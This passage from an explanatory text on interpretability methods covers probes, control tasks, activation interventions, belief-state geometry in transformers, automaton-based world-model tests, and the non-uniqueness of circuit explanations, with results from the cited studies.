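A diagnostic classifier is a probe trained to predict one of these columns from the hidden state at each step. Hupkes and colleagues used linear classifiers, so that the probe would read out a value rather than calculate it. The network was trained on expressions with at most seven numbers. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative results and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another classifier predicted whether the network should be adding or subtracting, with 93 per cent accuracy on expressions of this length.

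The two columns agree at five of the nine steps even in this short example, so the correlation of 0.52 does not mean that the network half follows the recursive procedure. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network follows the cumulative procedure only approximately. The classifier did badly on expressions whose brackets all close at the end, such as (8 − (5 − (3 − 2))), although these should be the easiest for the cumulative procedure because they never require it to recall an earlier sign. The predicted totals also changed a little at every symbol, while the true totals change only at numbers.

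The early cluster trees and plots could suggest an interpretation but did not measure how well it fitted. Diagnostic classifiers score each hypothesis at every step and can show where it fails. The analyst still has to think of the right hypothesis, and a third procedure might have scored higher than either of the two tested.

### Does the probe or the network hold the information?

A probe is a trained model, so it may have learned the task instead of reading the answer from the network. If every input produces a different hidden state, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any function of the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this.

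Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. English grammar doesn't help with the control task, so to do well, a probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorize the tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table shows the results for the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained recurrent language model.

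| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost equally on the real tags. The random tags show that the largest probe could have reached most of its score by memorizing words, so its 97.3 per cent is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2. Dropout, a common method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably limit memorization, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

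Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage may come from word identity, which is easier to decode from that layer.

The control task tests whether a probe can memorize arbitrary facts about words. Bullinaria's random groups were a similar check, but they tested whether a direction could separate arbitrary points. Comparison with an untrained network shows how much of the structure training added, which was Kolen's concern, but a probe on a trained network could still get most of its accuracy by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang therefore present control tasks as a complement to the untrained baseline.

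*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control tasks do not measure the probe alone, because the network's vectors may also encode random labels. Its method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection to control tasks seems right. The random tag depends only on the word, and the vectors hold the word's identity, so part of the control score reflects the network. Selectivity is still useful for comparing two probes on the same vectors, because both have the same information available.

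Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. The control has to match the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will let the model recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position.

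The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. These margins are large, since the score is how often a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Changing a state and watching the output

Elman did not test whether moving the hidden state would change the predicted verb. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) reported nearly that test on a much larger network, an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. The model has learned agreement if it gives *suggests* a higher probability than *suggest* after "An official estimate issued in 2003".

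Diagnostic classifiers were first trained to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. Classifiers on the second layer's hidden state averaged 90 per cent accuracy on sentences where the model chose the right verb form, and 62 per cent where it chose the wrong one. The difference appeared at the subject, before any misleading noun had occurred, which suggests that the model had stored the subject's number badly from the start.

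They then trained a separate classifier for each position in the sentence and tested it at all the others. Classifiers trained on the words between subject and verb worked at each other's positions, but those trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly. The network apparently encodes the subject's number in one form at the subject and in another between the subject and the verb. A single plot along fixed axes could easily hide this change.

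For the intervention, Giulianelli and colleagues stopped the network just after the subject and asked the classifier for the number. They shifted the activations slightly in the direction that reduced the classifier's error, then let the network read the rest of the sentence. For a two-label linear probe with weights w, trained in the usual way, the shift is

h′ = h + η (y − p) w

where p is the probability the probe gives to "plural", y is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and η is the step size, which they set to 0.5. If the probe gives a singular subject a 0.7 probability of being plural, the hidden state moves by −0.35w.

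| Test sentences | Correct verb without the shift | Correct verb with the shift |
|---|---|---|
| natural | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| nonsense, with the same grammar | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The shift reduced the number of errors by a third on the natural sentences and by a sixth on the nonsense ones. It left the model's other predictions almost unchanged. In the example above, the model had slightly preferred *suggest* to *suggests*. The shift clearly lowered the score for *suggest* and hardly changed the one for *suggests*.

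The early studies of clusters and components lacked this kind of evidence. Shifting the hidden state along a direction that only happened to match the labels would probably not have corrected a verb several words later. Giulianelli and colleagues had to supply the correct grammatical number for every sentence, so the model did not become better at grammar on its own. They also report no comparison with a random shift of the same size, which would have shown how much the direction mattered. Most of the errors remained, so the probe's direction is at best part of how the network handles agreement.

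### Belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues began with a prediction about what the hidden activations should look like. Suppose a hidden Markov model generates the training data. An observer who knows that model but sees only its symbols can't always tell which state it is in. The best the observer can do is keep a probability for each state, and this list of probabilities is called a belief state. After the symbol x, the belief state η changes to

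η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / ( η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1** )

where each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one given state to another, and **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each symbol selects a matrix, as in a weighted automaton.

One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Its three states are S₀, which emits 0, S₁, which emits 1, and Sᵣ, which emits either with equal probability. An observer who starts without knowing the position updates as follows:

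| Symbols seen | S₀ | S₁ | Sᵣ | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The next symbol is equally uncertain after 10 and after 101, but after 101 the observer knows that a random bit comes next, then a 0, then a 1. A network that merged the two belief states would predict the next symbol just as well but later symbols worse. Cleeremans and colleagues' network faced the same problem with nodes 1 and 3 of the Reber grammar.

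Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on data from such models. They then used linear regression to predict the belief state from the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its result. The regression is a linear probe whose targets are probabilities instead of labels. For one process with three states and three symbols, the theory predicts that the belief states form a fractal. A two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional vectors closely reproduced this fractal.

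Shai and colleagues tested whether the fractal could come from the architecture alone, a possibility raised by Kolen's random networks, or from a regression with enough freedom in 64 dimensions to fit any shape. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. When they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the data, it still worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre and the fractal disappeared.

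They also used a process in which two random bits are followed by their exclusive-or, as in Elman's 1990 stream. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between these states in the transformer matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that mattered only for later symbols. The full arrangement of belief states appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

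In computational mechanics, the belief states to which the process keeps returning correspond to the states of its epsilon-machine. This gives the analyst a target that does not depend on a grid or a number of clusters. But the analyst must know the process that generated the data, and the experiments used processes with only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For natural language, the belief states would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a transformer could at most hold a compressed version. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the transformer uses these vectors to update its beliefs. In 2026, Abdullah X came closer to such a test by swapping activations in transformers trained on similar data.

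### Testing prefixes against a known automaton

Vafa and colleagues ignore the hidden states and test whether a language model treats prefixes as the true automaton does. They use two tests:

- Compression: if two prefixes lead to the same state of the automaton, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two prefixes lead to different states, the model should allow a continuation after one that it does not allow after the other, and it should be the right continuation.

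For a model that generates strings without 000, the prefixes 1 and 01 both lead to state A, so the model should allow the same continuations after each. The prefix 10 leads to a different state, B. Both 0 and 1 can follow either 1 or 10, so looking one symbol ahead doesn't distinguish these two prefixes. The shortest continuation that does is 00, which the model should allow after 1 but not after 10.

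Tests that check only the next symbol can be misleading. In a version of Connect-4 in which play continues until the board is full, a move is valid if its column still has room. With 1,000 rows and seven columns, a model that chooses a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues turned a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets into an automaton and trained transformers on routes written as turns. The three training sets consisted of shortest paths, shortest paths with altered street lengths, and random walks. The current-intersection column gives the accuracy of a linear probe.

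| Training routes | Valid next turn | Current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model treats as distinguishing. Precision is the share of continuations treated as distinguishing by the model that are truly distinguishing.

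The random-walk model shows most clearly why a probe is not enough. A probe could read the current intersection from the model's activations 99 per cent of the time, yet for half the states the model allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. Here the divisions by path affected the output, unlike many of those that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had seen.

In the compression test, a pair of prefixes scores zero if the model allows even one continuation after one prefix but not the other. A turn counts as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 0.01. A score of 0.50 therefore does not mean that half the map is wrong. But Vafa and colleagues found other evidence of serious errors. When they drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it needed flyovers and streets with impossible directions. When they instead used routes from the true map with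 random errors added at the same rate, the resulting map was much better, so occasional random errors do not explain the result.

They also forced detours on the models. With a 10 per cent chance of a random detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99 to 8 per cent, while the random-walk model still found a valid route every time. The models rank in the same order on this test as on the compression scores, but there were only three models. Random walks also contain more of the unusual turns that a detour requires, which might explain the result without assuming that the model had learned a map.

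On the board game Othello, two models scored about equally on the older tests. On the new ones, the model trained on synthetic games scored well and the model trained on championship games scored poorly. Large language models solving seating puzzles also did poorly. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. According to the paper's text, no model exceeded 40 per cent on this test, but its table gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B). All these language models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

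Blair and Pollack's splitting method and the L* algorithm also compare prefixes by their continuations, but they build an automaton for the network. Vafa and colleagues' method requires the true automaton in advance and measures how closely the model matches it. Their scores are therefore closer to accuracy than to fidelity. A low score shows that the model departs from the true automaton, but not what the model follows instead.

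### Simplified models that fail on new data

Friedman and colleagues asked whether a simplified version of a network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers to close brackets correctly, using 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. A finite automaton for this language would need about ten trillion states, too many to draw.

They simplified the second layer's attention. At each position, attention compares a query vector with a key vector from each position it can draw on, and the best matches contribute most to the result. In these transformers, a good match points to the last bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications:

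- They kept only the directions with the most variance, as in PCA.
- They replaced each key and query with the nearest cluster centre.
- They made attention use only the single best match.

With four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's. Clustering had the same problem. The simplified vectors seemed to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lose finer ones that the model needed for new patterns.

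By contrast, a simplified version that used only the best match was slightly more accurate than the original model at depths beyond those in training, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time. The simplified version therefore makes the original look more capable than it is, as did the automata that outperformed their networks in the work of Giles and colleagues.

The gap also appeared in models that predict computer code. When a model was trained on Java, simplified versions matched it less well on other programming languages, but not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for repeated words. Simplifying one attention head, which seems to copy earlier text, reduced agreement on these words to 75 per cent in Java and as little as 61 per cent in other languages.

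*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. With only the first two principal components kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

Friedman and colleagues note that fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might reduce the gap in some cases. This would not help with an important feature that has little variance. They tested changes to one component at a time in small models, and they warn that simplifying a whole circuit might have a larger effect.

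### Several explanations of one network

An explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a feedforward network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the units and connections that links inputs to output.

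Researchers found 85 circuits in a network whose complete behaviour fits in a four-line table. Each circuit reproduced the network's answers perfectly without the rest of the network. When the researchers described each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, they found an average of about 536 possible descriptions per circuit, or 45,543 explanations of the network in total.

For example, suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. An analyst who counts everything above 0.25 as "on" will call the unit an OR gate, and one who sets the threshold at 0.65 will call it an AND gate, though both have read the activations correctly.

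Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Exclusive-or can be computed as "a or b, but not both", as "a without b, or b without a", or by many other equivalent formulas. To test whether a group of units holds one of the algorithm's intermediate values, the analyst replaces the group's activations with those from a run on another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This is a stricter version of Giulianelli and colleagues' intervention. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms, but found 159 ways of matching one of them to the network that passed every such test, including at least one for each algorithm.

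Larger networks allowed more explanations. The median number of circuit descriptions was 38 with two units per hidden layer and 910,000 with five, even though the count included only the sparser circuits. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, but still left more than one explanation. A search of the last few layers of a larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, found 3,209 valid circuits.

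Each description must be consistent, so that running the network and then naming its activations gives the same result as naming them first and then applying the gates. For an exact minimal automaton, the definition of equivalent states allows only one consistent way to name the reachable hidden states. Méloux and colleagues ask which units compute which intermediate value within a single pass through the network, and no comparable theorem singles out one answer.

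Méloux and colleagues fixed the standards for an explanation and still got many incompatible ones, partly because those standards let the analyst choose which activation values count as "on". This is in one way more troubling than the observers' paradox, where fixing the measurement removes the conflict. However, the explanations all give the same outputs for the network and differ only in how it computes them.

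Whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same network depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position on which an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behavior and helps people control it. If only one explanation is acceptable, they think stricter standards could help, such as requiring it to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. They acknowledge that their networks were tiny and that large language models might be different, but argue that someone would have to show why.

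### When the mapping does the work

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) criticize causal abstraction, the theory behind such tests. Under this theory, an algorithm explains a network if some map connects the network's activations to the algorithm's variables and interventions on the two have matching effects. Researchers nearly always use linear maps, but the definition does not require them. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a map of unlimited flexibility can connect any network to any algorithm.

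If a network's activations are different for every input, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them and calculate whatever value the algorithm needs. Because the map does the computing, we learn almost nothing about the network from the match. Hewitt and Liang gave the same warning about powerful probes.

The result also recalls Putnam's claim, which Kolen and Pollack discussed, that any open physical system can be interpreted as any finite automaton. The usual answer to Putnam is to restrict which interpretations count, and allowing only linear maps is one such restriction. Sutter and colleagues reply that this restriction assumes networks store information linearly. Without that assumption, they see no principled way to balance the map's complexity against the quality of the match.

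*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the theory and takes up the same question of which maps to allow. It reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, which gives the linear restriction some empirical support. The support is weaker for small networks. The paper cites recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the symbols in onion-like layers that no linear map captures. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the exclusive-or process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The failure of a linear map therefore does not prove that the network lacks the variable, but allowing more flexible maps creates the risk that one will succeed even when the variable is absent.
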